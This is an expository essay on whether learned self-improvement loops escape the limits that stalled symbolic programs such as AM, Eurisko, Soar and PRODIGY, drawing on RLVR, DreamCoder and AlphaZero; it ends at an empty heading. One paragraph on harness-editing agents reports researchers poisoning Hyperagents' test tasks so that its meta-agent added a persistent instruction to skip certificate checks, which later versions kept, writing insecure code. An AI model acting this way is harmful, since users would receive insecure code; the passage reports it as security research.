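# Whether learned self-improvement loops escape the limits that stopped symbolic self-improving programs

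## The symbolic programs, the modern loops and the five diagnoses

A self-improvement loop is a process that repeatedly turns a system's own outputs or experience into lasting changes to that system. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Between the mid-1970s and the 1990s, American researchers wrote several programs that added to their own concepts or rules. These programs were symbolic, meaning they held their knowledge as explicit definitions and if-then rules that a person could read. The best known are AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts, and Soar and PRODIGY, which learned from the problems they solved. All four improved for a time, and then each one stopped or slowed down.

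Today's loops build on language models instead, and research on them is growing very fast. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them date from 2026, though the sample leans towards recent work. Whether these loops escape the old limits depends on what those limits were, and the people who examined the symbolic programs gave five different answers.

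In both the symbolic programs and the modern loops, the improver is the part that proposes changes, as distinct from the part that does the tasks. Either kind of system has reached a plateau when further rounds bring no gain on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. The program explored elementary mathematics without a set problem or goal. It defined concepts, gathered examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it could not prove anything. According to *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979), it started with 115 concepts, mostly basic notions about sets. Each concept was a record with 25 slots, which held such things as its definition, known examples, generalizations and a number for its worth. The definitions and procedures in those slots were small Lisp programs, so AM could run a definition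 to test whether an object fitted it. AM made new concepts by altering or combining pieces of this code.

AM's only control mechanism was an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. A typical task was "fill in examples of primes". AM carried out the top task, then returned to the list for the next. It did this work with about 250 heuristics (if-then rules of thumb), which could fill a slot, create a concept or add a task to the agenda. For instance, when a concept had very few examples, one heuristic added a task to generalize it, with the reason that a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. The reasons attached to a task determined its priority and how much time and memory AM would spend on it.

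In an excerpt Lenat printed from one run, AM had just defined "divisors-of" and computed 26 examples in 9.2 seconds. A heuristic that favours extreme cases then led AM to look at numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, all 11 of them perfect squares. AM made both groups into new concepts, found that the square roots of the numbers in the second group all seemed to belong to the first, and raised the ratings of the concepts involved. The user then renamed "numbers with two divisors" as "primes".

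In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, of which mathematicians already knew about half. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). AM used the same heuristics to propose concepts and to rate them, and the set of heuristics never changed. By Lenat's account, they became less effective as AM's concepts moved further from its initial ones.

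Eurisko, AM's successor, was designed to modify its own heuristics, which AM could not do. In AM, a heuristic was a block of Lisp code attached to a concept. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program in which every heuristic is itself a concept, with its content spread over dozens of slots. These include a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, a slower test of whether it is, several kinds of action, a record of past successes and failures, and a worth. A heuristic that could modify a mathematical concept could therefore modify another heuristic in the same way.

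Lenat also wrote the control loop (choose a task, carry it out, review the result) as concepts that the program could edit, but its edits always produced bugs.

Eurisko's most famous run was in a space-war game called Traveller, where players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated a battle, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and wrote candidate design rules that would have favoured the winner. Over dozens of simulations, it lowered the worth rating of energy guns from 500 to 100, because a ship could carry enough armour to make them useless. The journalist George Johnson describes another sign of the program's growth: at first every concept listed Lenat as its creator, but more and more came to list a heuristic. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organizers changed the rules, in 1982.

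Eurisko did less well in mathematics. Starting from about 200 concepts, it considered another thousand in 500 hours of running and rated 200 of them interesting, a judgment that people later confirmed. Eleven of the 200 were useful new heuristics and seven were new kinds of slot, so Eurisko did improve itself a little. But Lenat admits that none of the new heuristics was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory, which was what the experiment was meant to find.

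### Soar and PRODIGY

Soar and PRODIGY aimed, more modestly, to avoid solving the same problem twice. Soar dates from the early 1980s and is still in use, with reinforcement learning and other parts added since, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). It solves a problem by applying operators that lead from one state to the next. When its rules do not settle what to do, for example because two operators look equally acceptable, it reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it. Once it has solved the subgoal, it writes a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions are the features of the original situation that Soar tested while working on the subgoal, and its action is the result. The next time those features occur, the chunk fires and there is no impasse. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reports measurements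 from a version of Soar that configured computers. Chunking cut the effort within a single run by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6 and shortened a repeat of the same task by a factor of 20 to 200, but little carried over to different tasks.

PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, searched for a sequence of given operators that led from a starting state to a goal. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) describes how control rules guided this search by selecting, rejecting or preferring an option at each choice. For example, if two metal parts both need a hole and one is already clamped in the drill press, a sensible rule prefers to drill that one first. People could write such rules by hand, or PRODIGY could derive them through explanation-based learning. After a search, it used its description of the domain to explain why a choice had turned out well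 or badly, then turned the explanation into a rule. *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* (Minton and Carbonell) explains that PRODIGY learned from failures and conflicts between goals as well as from solutions.

### The modern loops

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, a program runs the model over a very large body of text. At each position, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The result is a base model. Pretraining is not itself a self-improvement loop, since the text comes mostly from people, but every modern loop described below starts from a base model, whereas the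 symbolic program AM started from 115 concepts that Lenat had typed in.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the base model further on its own attempts. The reward is called verifiable because a mechanical check computes it, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a comparison with a known answer.

1. The model receives a problem and produces a group of answers, say eight. Sampling is random, so the answers differ.
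2. The check gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program averages the rewards over the group. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer stands 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below.
4. The program changes the weights so as to make the answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to these differences. Then it moves on to other problems.

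Let x be the problem, y_i the i-th answer, r_i its reward and r̄ the group's average reward. The weights move in the direction of the sum over i of (r_i − r̄) ∇ log p(y_i | x), where ∇ log p(y_i | x) is the direction that raises the probability of answer y_i fastest. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards and cap the size of a single step. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every difference r_i − r̄ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RLVR can therefore only strengthen a correct answer that the model has already produced at least once.

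RLVR needs a supply of problems, and self-play can generate them. In a board game, the program plays against a copy of itself, the result of the game is the reward, and the opponent gets stronger as the program does. With language models, one copy typically proposes problems while another tries to solve them, and a check such as running the code determines which copy succeeded. Chen and colleagues include under self-play a "zero-data" form that starts with only a base model, although the base model was itself trained on a large amount of human writing.

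Other loops leave the model's weights unchanged and instead let an agent change its harness. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools and observing the results. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible (instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them). The mildest form of this change is a skill library. After finishing a task, the agent writes down the procedure that worked, as text or code. For a new task, the harness searches the library and gives the model the entries that seem relevant. This is similar to how Soar stores and reuses chunks.

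Some agents, such as Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine (both mentioned by Chen and colleagues), also rewrite the code of their harness. Usually the agent proposes an edit to its own program, the edited version attempts a set of test tasks, and the system keeps or discards the edit based on the score. In Hyperagents, a "meta-agent" can edit both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making edits. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that the researchers Roesner and Kohno tampered with the system's test tasks so that they involved self-signed security certificates. The meta-agent then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after more rounds on a clean set of tests. Lenat's attempts to let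 Eurisko edit its control loop had crashed, whereas this edit worked but was prompted by faulty evidence from the tampered tasks.

### A fixed check or a moving one

These loops differ in what they hold constant. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement and has no fixed external standard. RLVR with an answer key is bounded. Progress against a fixed evaluator is easy to measure and can be expected to level off. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded loops.

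The line is useful, but it treats two separate changes as one. A loop can change its improver without changing its standard, or the reverse. For example, an agent may rewrite its own editing procedure while an unchanged benchmark still determines which edits are kept. Pu and colleagues define recursive self-improvement by the improver only. In their terms, a learner has a bias, which is its preferences among policies that fit its experience equally well, and an update function that revises this bias. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the system also revises the update function and uses the revised one in later rounds. This definition allows the outside test to stay fixed.

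Eurisko shows why the two should be kept separate. Lenat tried it in eight domains, and it could alter its own heuristics in all of them. In the game Traveller, a simulated battle decided which fleet was better, and the heuristics could not change how the battle was judged. In mathematics, the heuristics also supplied the ratings, so changing them could change what counted as a good concept. By that measure, Eurisko was more open-ended in 1983 than most of what researchers build now. It did better in Traveller, where the check was fixed, than in mathematics.

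### The five diagnoses

Ken Haase at MIT, who partly rebuilt AM, blamed its vocabulary, the set of primitive terms and operations in which a system can express a concept, a rule or an action. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argued that the part of a program that forms concepts must be able to take its own products as inputs, because otherwise the program can only work through combinations of its original terms, and there are not very many. The heuristic that led AM from sets to numbers failed this requirement, and it fired once. Lenat had pointed first to AM's inability to find new heuristics, the limit that *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown) starts from, and then to a lucky fit between Lisp and mathematics.

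The diagnosis of deductive closure comes from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. A system's deductive closure is everything that follows logically from the knowledge it already contains, however long the derivation. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) pointed to LEX, a program that practised symbolic integration. Given enough time, LEX could have solved all its problems from the start, so practice made it faster but added nothing to its knowledge. The same is true of Soar's ordinary chunks and the rules that PRODIGY derived by explaining its own searches.

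Evaluation is ungrounded when a program scores its products by a measure that nothing outside the program corrects. AM's ratings were ungrounded in this way. Lenat (1983) noted a version of this problem in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, observing that a program that does all its experiments inside a Newtonian simulator can rediscover only Newtonian mechanics.

Match cost is the work of finding which stored rules apply to the current situation, and it accumulates as a program learns. In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) stated the condition for PRODIGY that the benefit of applying the rules must, over time, exceed their match cost. Otherwise, learning makes the system worse, which is known as the utility problem.

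Metalevel overhead is the extra work created by a system's metalevel, the part that reasons about, chooses or changes the system's own reasoning. Lenat found that testing a heuristic in Eurisko took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because one trial of a heuristic might mean creating and testing a dozen concepts. In mathematics, Eurisko rarely tried to invent heuristics or slots, yet these attempts took about a quarter of its time.

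The five diagnoses explain the limits of different programs, and no program suffers from all five to the same degree. AM never added a heuristic and had no machinery for testing one, so neither the time spent matching learned rules nor metalevel overhead can explain why it stopped. PRODIGY could test unambiguously whether a plan reached its goal, so ungrounded evaluation hardly applies to it. Deductive closure applies to programs that learn by analysing their own solutions, whereas AM induced a general law about numbers with three divisors from 11 examples. Two diagnoses can still be true of the same program, since PRODIGY's rules could add no knowledge and also take time to test.

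The evidence for these diagnoses is mostly argument after the fact. Dietterich complained in a post on Usenet, an early online discussion network, that nobody had followed AM up with studies of why it succeeded and why it failed, and he called this a failure of method. Haase's partial reconstruction is an exception. The evidence on match cost and metalevel overhead is stronger because both can be timed.

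### Removed, reduced or relocated

When a newer system replaces an older one, it may remove, reduce or relocate a limit on the older system. A reduced limit still applies, but later or more weakly. A relocated limit constrains a different part of the system, and is easily mistaken for a removed one because measurements at the original place no longer detect it.

PRODIGY's explanation-based rules stayed within the deductive closure of its domain description. But Veloso and colleagues describe another module that detected when the real domain behaved differently from the description and ran experiments to correct the description. These corrections did not follow from anything already in the program, so deductive closure no longer limited that module.

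Eurisko slowed the growth of match cost but did not stop it. The program arranged its heuristics in a tree from general to specific and consulted only those attached to the concept at hand or to its generalizations. Lenat estimated that the number of rules to check then grew with the logarithm of the total. Going from a thousand rules to a million would roughly double the checking, whereas with a plain list it would multiply the checking by a thousand.

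An agent with a skill library is an example of relocation. It has no rule matcher, so it avoids the matching work that slowed PRODIGY, but its harness still has to find the right skill among all those stored. According to Pu and colleagues, accumulated skills can impair both retrieval and task performance.

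## Whether a system can form new concepts or only recombine given ones

The fixed-vocabulary diagnosis runs in four steps.

1. A program defines a new concept by applying its operations (intersect two classes, restrict a function to a subset, and so on) to terms it already has.
2. If the operations accept only the original terms, the supply of new concepts is limited. It is a polynomial in the number of terms, and its degree is the largest number of terms that any operation combines. From AM's 115 starting concepts, an operation on two terms can produce at most 115 × 115 = 13,225 results.
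3. A program that keeps searching a space of this size runs out of new concepts.
4. To continue, the program must use concepts it has made as terms in further definitions.

The simplest form of this argument does not apply to AM, because AM reused many of its own concepts. For example, it used its concept of divisors to form the concept of primes. Lenat and Haase therefore had to look for a more specific fault in the program.

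### Lenat's two explanations

Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, blamed AM's growing share of useless definitions on missing heuristics. When AM worked on twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), it had no heuristics about them. It had built the concept from set union through addition, multiplication, divisors and primes, and only set union had any heuristics attached. AM therefore explored arithmetic without what Lenat called common sense about arithmetic. It defined numbers that are both odd and even, and it conjectured that 3, 5, 7 is the only prime triple without the reason, which is that one of any three numbers spaced 2 apart is divisible by 3.

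Lenat argued that a heuristic is only good in some fields. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to test a conjecture in plane geometry, but it misleads in real analysis, because people draw smooth curves and the conjecture may concern functions that are not smooth. He also reported that AM soon began to flounder in plane geometry too, after he gave it a few dozen concepts from that field. This counts against the idea that AM stalled simply because its vocabulary was too small, since it also stalled with a larger one.

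Lenat tried the obvious remedy, which was to let heuristics work on heuristics. The results were terrible, and trying to understand them led him to his second explanation, which concerns the language AM used to write its concepts. AM defined "set of sets" with a two-line Lisp program that checked that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in this code, it got a working definition of "list of lists", a sensible and more general concept. Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics. AM was in effect searching through short Lisp programs, and it was lucky that so many of them were worth finding.

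As AM built concepts on concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to them rarely produced anything sensible anymore. Heuristics were a bigger problem from the start. Many had conditions or actions more than a page long, and Lisp is not especially suited to expressing rules of thumb, so altering them almost always gave useless rules. To fix this, Lenat divided the code among many specialized slots. For example, many rules printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot for final printing and moved that code there. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same operations began to yield valid heuristics. Eurisko also defined new kinds of slots itself, on average one for every seven heuristics it found.

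Lenat and Brown concluded that representation is crucial to forming theories. The shrinking code is decent evidence for this, though Lenat made the change gradually over six years, while much else about the program also changed. He also admitted that his overall account was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable field from the same runs he used them to explain.

### Haase's closure condition

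Haase thought the analysis of Lisp was correct but incomplete. Multiplication was one code change away from AM's starting point and divisors were only five away, so an exhaustive search would have found both. Good notation alone gave AM no way to choose which of its discoveries to build on. Haase therefore studied how AM extended its own vocabulary, and concluded that concept formation must accept the concepts it produces as inputs.

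Many of AM's heuristics produced concepts that could be used to form further ones. One heuristic took two overlapping classes and defined their intersection, a class that could itself be intersected with others. Another restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs, which gave a new operation. AM used this second heuristic to restrict addition to primes, found that the sums seemed to cover the even numbers, and so reached Goldbach's conjecture.

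Haase thought that many of AM's most powerful heuristics did not meet it, and his main example is the one that took AM from sets to numbers. Lenat called it CANONIZE, and its job was to find a standard form for the members of a class A. It took two tests on pairs of members, p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the looser of the two, and looked for a function f from A to A such that

p₁(x, y) is true exactly when p₂(f(x), f(y)) is true.

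Lenat gave AM a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether they have the same size. AM then looked for a function that would make two lists equal exactly when they have the same size. The function it found replaces every element with the symbol T, so (a, b, c) and (dog, cat, cow) both become (T, T, T). AM then studied the lists of Ts as a class of their own. Lenat named them "numbers", and joining two of them became addition.

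The formula allows a second use. For example, if A is the whole numbers, p₁ is "leaves the same remainder when divided by 3" and p₂ is "equal", then the function that sends each number to its remainder satisfies the formula. Its three values, 0, 1 and 2, are the numbers of arithmetic modulo 3. But AM's code was much narrower than the formula. According to Haase, it could recognize only a handful of relations that arise from simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering elements. A list of identical Ts has hardly any structure of that kind left, so CANONIZE was of no further use after it first worked.

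AM stored (T, T, T) but never stored the class of all three-element lists that (T, T, T) stands for. Lenat made that connection himself when he chose the name "numbers". AM could keep combining concepts within number theory, but it could not repeat the step that had taken it from lists to numbers.

In Cyrano, his own discovery program, Haase replaced CANONIZE with a procedure that maps each object to the class of all objects related to it. The class of all five-element lists, for example, becomes a concept in the same format as every other. Operations on lists carry over to these classes, so joining lists automatically becomes addition. An early prototype, closely based on AM and Eurisko, matched about half of AM's reported performance. The version designed around closure was still unfinished in 1987, and Haase predicted, but had not shown, that it would get from numbers to modular arithmetic.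 His condition is therefore supported by a convincing analysis of one heuristic, but not by a program that met the condition and kept forming new concepts.

Closure also makes the number of concepts grow exponentially with each cycle, because new concepts can be built from earlier ones. Haase had no tested way to prune them. He granted that a closed program would keep running but would have to revise its heuristics to keep finding anything good, so Lenat's problem of missing heuristics remains.

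### Lisp could always express everything

An obvious objection is that AM never had a vocabulary limit. It wrote its concepts in Lisp, a universal language that can express any computation given enough time and memory, so every concept it failed to reach was expressible from the start. On this view, no modern system can be credited with removing such a limit.

The premise is true of the language, but AM was limited by what its improver could do with the language. CANONIZE could not recognize remainders, even though Lisp could express them. A program that makes small changes to code is also about as unlikely to reach a concept that takes half a page to write down as one it cannot write at all.

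An experiment can separate the two kinds of limit if it leaves the expressive power of a language alone and changes only which expressions are short. DreamCoder comes close to this. It is a system that solves problems by writing small programs, and Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, had it learn by repeating three phases:

- While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, most of them given as a few examples of inputs and outputs.
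- In the "abstraction" phase, it rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looks for parts they share, and adds a part to its library as a new function if doing so shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
- In the "dreaming" phase, it trains a neural network on its past solutions and on random problems made from the library, so that the network can guide the next search.

Suppose that one solution doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Written in the most basic terms, the two programs share little visible code. DreamCoder searches a compressed set of about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite them and finds that both contain a function that applies some operation to each element, which programmers call "map". Once map is in the library, later solutions can use it and later functions can build on it, which is what Haase asked for.

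On list problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest element, then the n-th largest, and finally to sort. In less than ten minutes, it found a sorting program that makes five calls to library functions. The same program makes 32 calls when written in the starting functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. The library speeds up the search by making the program shorter. If there are 20 functions to choose from at each step, there are roughly 4 × 10⁴¹ programs of 32 calls. Adding 20 learned functions doubles the choices at each step, but there are only about 100 million programs of five calls.

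The gains carried over to tasks that DreamCoder had not practised. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. Variants that stored whole solutions as new functions, without extracting the shared parts, solved fewer unseen tasks. In another test, DreamCoder started with little more than recursion and a few functions from 1959 Lisp. It solved all 20 introductory programming exercises and rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of modern functional programming, using about a year of processor time. The starting language could already express all of these programs, but learning made them practical to find.

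DreamCoder thus automates what Lenat did mostly by hand, which was to keep changing the vocabulary so that useful ideas stay short. This makes vocabulary less of a limit, but people still chose the tasks. DreamCoder typically took about a day to converge on a given set of tasks. Ellis and colleagues name agents that generate their own problems as an important next step.

### Features that nobody specified

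DreamCoder's library consists of readable code. A neural network has no such list of concepts, and its vocabulary, if the word applies, consists of patterns in the numbers it computes. The network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. One activation might be

h = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are activations from the previous layer, the w's are weights and g is a simple fixed function. At the start of training the weights are random and h corresponds to nothing in particular. The training program then measures the network's error with a formula called the loss, L, and changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to −(∂L/∂h) · g′ · xᵢ, where g′ is the slope of g. If a larger h would have lowered the loss, the weights rise on whichever inputs were positive at the time. Over many examples, h comes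 to respond to a combination of inputs that is useful to the later layers. Nobody chose the combination, and often nobody has a name for it.

A network built this way meets Haase's condition in two respects. Each layer turns lists of numbers into lists of numbers, so the next layer can use any feature as input. Each round of training also starts from the features that earlier rounds produced. This shows that networks can build concepts on concepts, but we need measurements to tell whether a given network has formed any that people did not already have.

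DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights and the rules, and became stronger than any human. Earlier researchers had found human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts unfamiliar to humans.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" treats a concept as a direction v in the space of a layer's activations. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, where z is the list of activations for that position. The researchers looked for new concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They then computed the simplest v (the one with the smallest sum of absolute values) that scored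 the preferred line consistently higher, or consistently lower when the point of the plan was to avoid something. When they tested the same kind of calculation on labelled human concepts, it classified unseen positions correctly 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for a set of strategic themes. Pushing the network's activations along the direction for a theme also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the network does use these directions when it chooses a move.

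Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

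Schut and colleagues also took 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and human games, and counted the independent directions they produced in AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and human games 7,857, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The 5% difference suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something that human play lacks. But because both counts come from AlphaZero's network, they compare two sets of games and don't show which concepts human players have.

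The test with people addresses this more directly. Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles in each phase, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four players studied AlphaZero's lines, leaving no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. But at least one concept does seem to have been learned. The player who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four plans at first and two of four afterwards, and described one of the ideas as "not natural".

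The study gives some support to the view that AlphaZero only recombines known ideas. In one puzzle AlphaZero moves its bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's position, as human players also do. Unusually, in one line of play the weakness makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later. Schut and colleagues found that the concept behind this puzzle is closely related to the familiar notions of space and recapture. But a concept can be new even if it is definable from older ones, as numbers were from lists. By Haase's standard, a concept is new if the system can go on to build with it. The teachability filter comes close to testing this, because an earlier version of the network could learn the concept from examples and apply it to positions it had never seen. Self-play in chess therefore appears to escape the limit that stopped CANONIZE.

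### When training starts from a finished vocabulary

The result does not automatically carry over to language models. AlphaZero began with random weights, so self-play must have produced every feature in its network. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) begins with a base model that already has many features, most of them learned from human text. RLVR could improve the model by building new features, or only by changing how strongly existing features influence the next token, much as Eurisko could raise or lower the worth of a concept without defining another. The update rule allows both, since it adjusts weights in whatever direction makes the rewarded answers more probable.

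Schut and colleagues' method for measuring novelty suggests a way to tell new concepts from recombined ones. One could take directions that matter to the model after RLVR and check how well a fixed number of directions from the base model can reconstruct them. If the reconstruction is nearly perfect, training has mainly re-weighted what was there. Counting independent directions would be less informative, because a language model's layers typically have a few thousand dimensions, and a large sample of text can fill them all both before and after training. Even a good reconstruction would leave some doubt, since a new concept need not be a single direction.

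### What stays fixed in a modern loop

Even a loop that forms new features leaves much of the system unchanged. Some of the fixed parts make certain concepts impossible to form, while others only make concepts harder to find.

A language model's most literal vocabulary is its list of tokens, but this list matters least to whether the model can form new concepts, because most such lists can spell any string of characters. A new concept has no token of its own and may take many tokens to describe, but the model can define a short name for it and use that name afterwards.

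The fixed number of layers in a network strictly limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in a single pass. A language model can carry out more steps by writing intermediate results as text and reading them back. The limit then depends on how much text the model can hold and how long it may run. AlphaZero cannot write notes, but its search extends it beyond what the network can compute in one pass.

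A system's interface to the outside world can set an absolute limit on the concepts it can test. AlphaZero receives 119 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares and can only make legal moves, so no amount of training would let it test a concept about anything else. An agent that writes and runs code has a universal programming language, but it still cannot measure anything its tools do not reach. Lenat's discovery program would have had the same limit in a Newtonian simulator, however rich its vocabulary.

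Checkers differ in how they treat new concepts. A proof checker such as Lean accepts new definitions, so a loop can extend the formal language much as DreamCoder extends its library. The axioms stay the same, however, and some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. An answer key is cruder in one respect, because it compares only final results. It allows any concept, but a model gets credit for a good one only when it helps the model reach a correct answer.

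The loss does not limit what a network can express, but it strongly influences what the network learns. Nothing in training favors creating or keeping a feature that never lowers the loss. In learned loops, the vocabulary limit therefore now comes largely from the tasks and rewards that determine which terms are useful, rather than from the terms the improver can handle. This is easy to see in DreamCoder because its libraries are readable. It learned arches and staircases when its tasks were block towers, and inner products when they were laws of physics, because those functions made the solutions shorter.

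## Deductive closure and the cost of search

AlphaZero found chess ideas that grandmasters had not seen, but in one sense it discovered nothing new, because the rules of chess already determined which moves were good. The diagnosis of deductive closure is a precise version of this doubt, applied to learning programs.

### Adding knowledge and adding speed

The claim rests on what the computer scientist Allen Newell called the knowledge level, a description of a program by its goals and knowledge alone. This description sets no limit on time or memory, so a program counts as knowing every logical consequence of the facts it holds. Dietterich compared a program's knowledge at two times. The program has learned at the knowledge level if it can answer every question it could answer before and at least one more. If it only reaches the same answers faster, it has learned at the symbol level.

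Suppose a database holds the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. It can already deduce that Socrates is mortal, so storing that answer for next time is symbol-level learning. Adding the fact that Homer is a man is knowledge-level learning, because the database could not deduce that Homer is mortal without it.

Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* applies the distinction to a program that judges whether one object can safely go on top of another. The program's theory lets it calculate the objects' weights from volume and density and compare them. Given a box of volume 3 and density 2 and another of volume 5 and density 4, it derives that the first can go on the second, because 6 is less than 20. It then stores a general rule that x can go on y if volume times density is smaller for x than for y. The rule saves work later, but the program could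 have derived it without seeing any boxes.

The general argument covers every program that learns only by explaining its own solutions:

1. The program starts with a theory T, which it treats as true.
2. It solves a problem and explains the solution by a derivation from T.
3. It turns the explanation into a rule r, keeping only the conditions that the derivation used. The same derivation works in every case that r covers, so r follows from T.
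4. Adding r to T leaves the set of consequences unchanged. If Cn(T) stands for everything that follows from T, then Cn(T ∪ {r}) = Cn(T).
5. The same is true of the next rule, and so of any number of rounds.

### Soar's reply

The argument is valid, so the Soar researchers challenged its premise. *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell, 1987), their first reply, used chunking to memorize facts from outside. Simply copying a new fact did not work, because Soar tested the fact while copying it, and the resulting chunk would fire only when the fact was already present. Soar instead had to rebuild the fact from pieces it already held, such as letters, and store the result.

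Three years later, Rosenbloom and Aasman, in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, dropped the assumption that the program treats its whole theory as true. Suppose a program classifies dolphins as fish, but can also construct the statements "dolphins are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". Someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The two statements would explain this, which is a reason to accept them. In the extreme case, the theory can generate every possible statement, the program initially accepts none, and examples determine which ones it accepts.

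Rosenbloom and Aasman had Soar learn the concept "good" this way. Each object had a mobility, a shape and a size, and Soar's knowledge included the broader classes these values fall into.

- The first good object was wheeled, square and large. Soar stored every description that fitted: wheeled, mobile or any mobility; square, regular, polygon or any shape; large or any size.
- The second good object was tracked, elliptical and large. Soar stored new chunks that rejected "wheeled", "square", "regular" and "polygon".
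- The third object was stationary, rectangular and large, and it was not good. Soar rejected "any mobility", which left "mobile".

By then Soar had concluded that good objects are mobile and can have any shape, but it had not yet determined whether they had to be large. Neither conclusion followed from its initial knowledge.

The reply shows that chunking can take part in knowledge-level learning, but it does not refute the argument about closure, because the new knowledge came from the examples and from human-written rules for generalizing. Rosenbloom and Aasman grant that chunking stored the results of the induction without making them more general. They also found that Soar could run its chunks but not inspect them, so they had to build a second explanation mechanism on top of the first to bring ordinary explanations into the induction.

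Their extreme case looks a lot like RLVR, with the reward in place of the examples.

### How much a closure can hold

A closed system need not run out of things to find as soon as Dietterich's diagnosis suggests. AM was in real danger of exhausting its stock of combinations, but a deductive closure can be enormously larger. The closure of the usual axioms of set theory contains every theorem provable from them, which covers nearly all of modern mathematics. A simple program could list these theorems by checking every possible proof in order of length. It would eventually reach every theorem, but it would find almost none of the interesting ones within billions of years.

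At the knowledge level, anyone who has learned the rules of chess already plays perfectly, and a grandmaster's years of study add no knowledge. Dietterich called this very unsatisfying. He divided the grandmaster into two systems, one that knows the rules and could in principle search every game, and another that recognizes good and bad positions. The second system does gain knowledge as the grandmaster studies. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, later described an alternative from the logicians Fagin and Halpern, which counts a belief as explicit only if the program has stored it or can compute it within a fixed time. By that definition, finding a faster way to derive a consequence of existing knowledge can count as learning.

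The same problem arises for language models. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so with a proof checker and unlimited attempts, even a model with random weights will eventually produce every proof that fits in its context window. RLVR against a proof checker is therefore symbol-level learning, like LEX's practice at integration. We can infer very little from this classification about what the trained model can do in a week.

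### A derivation of six steps

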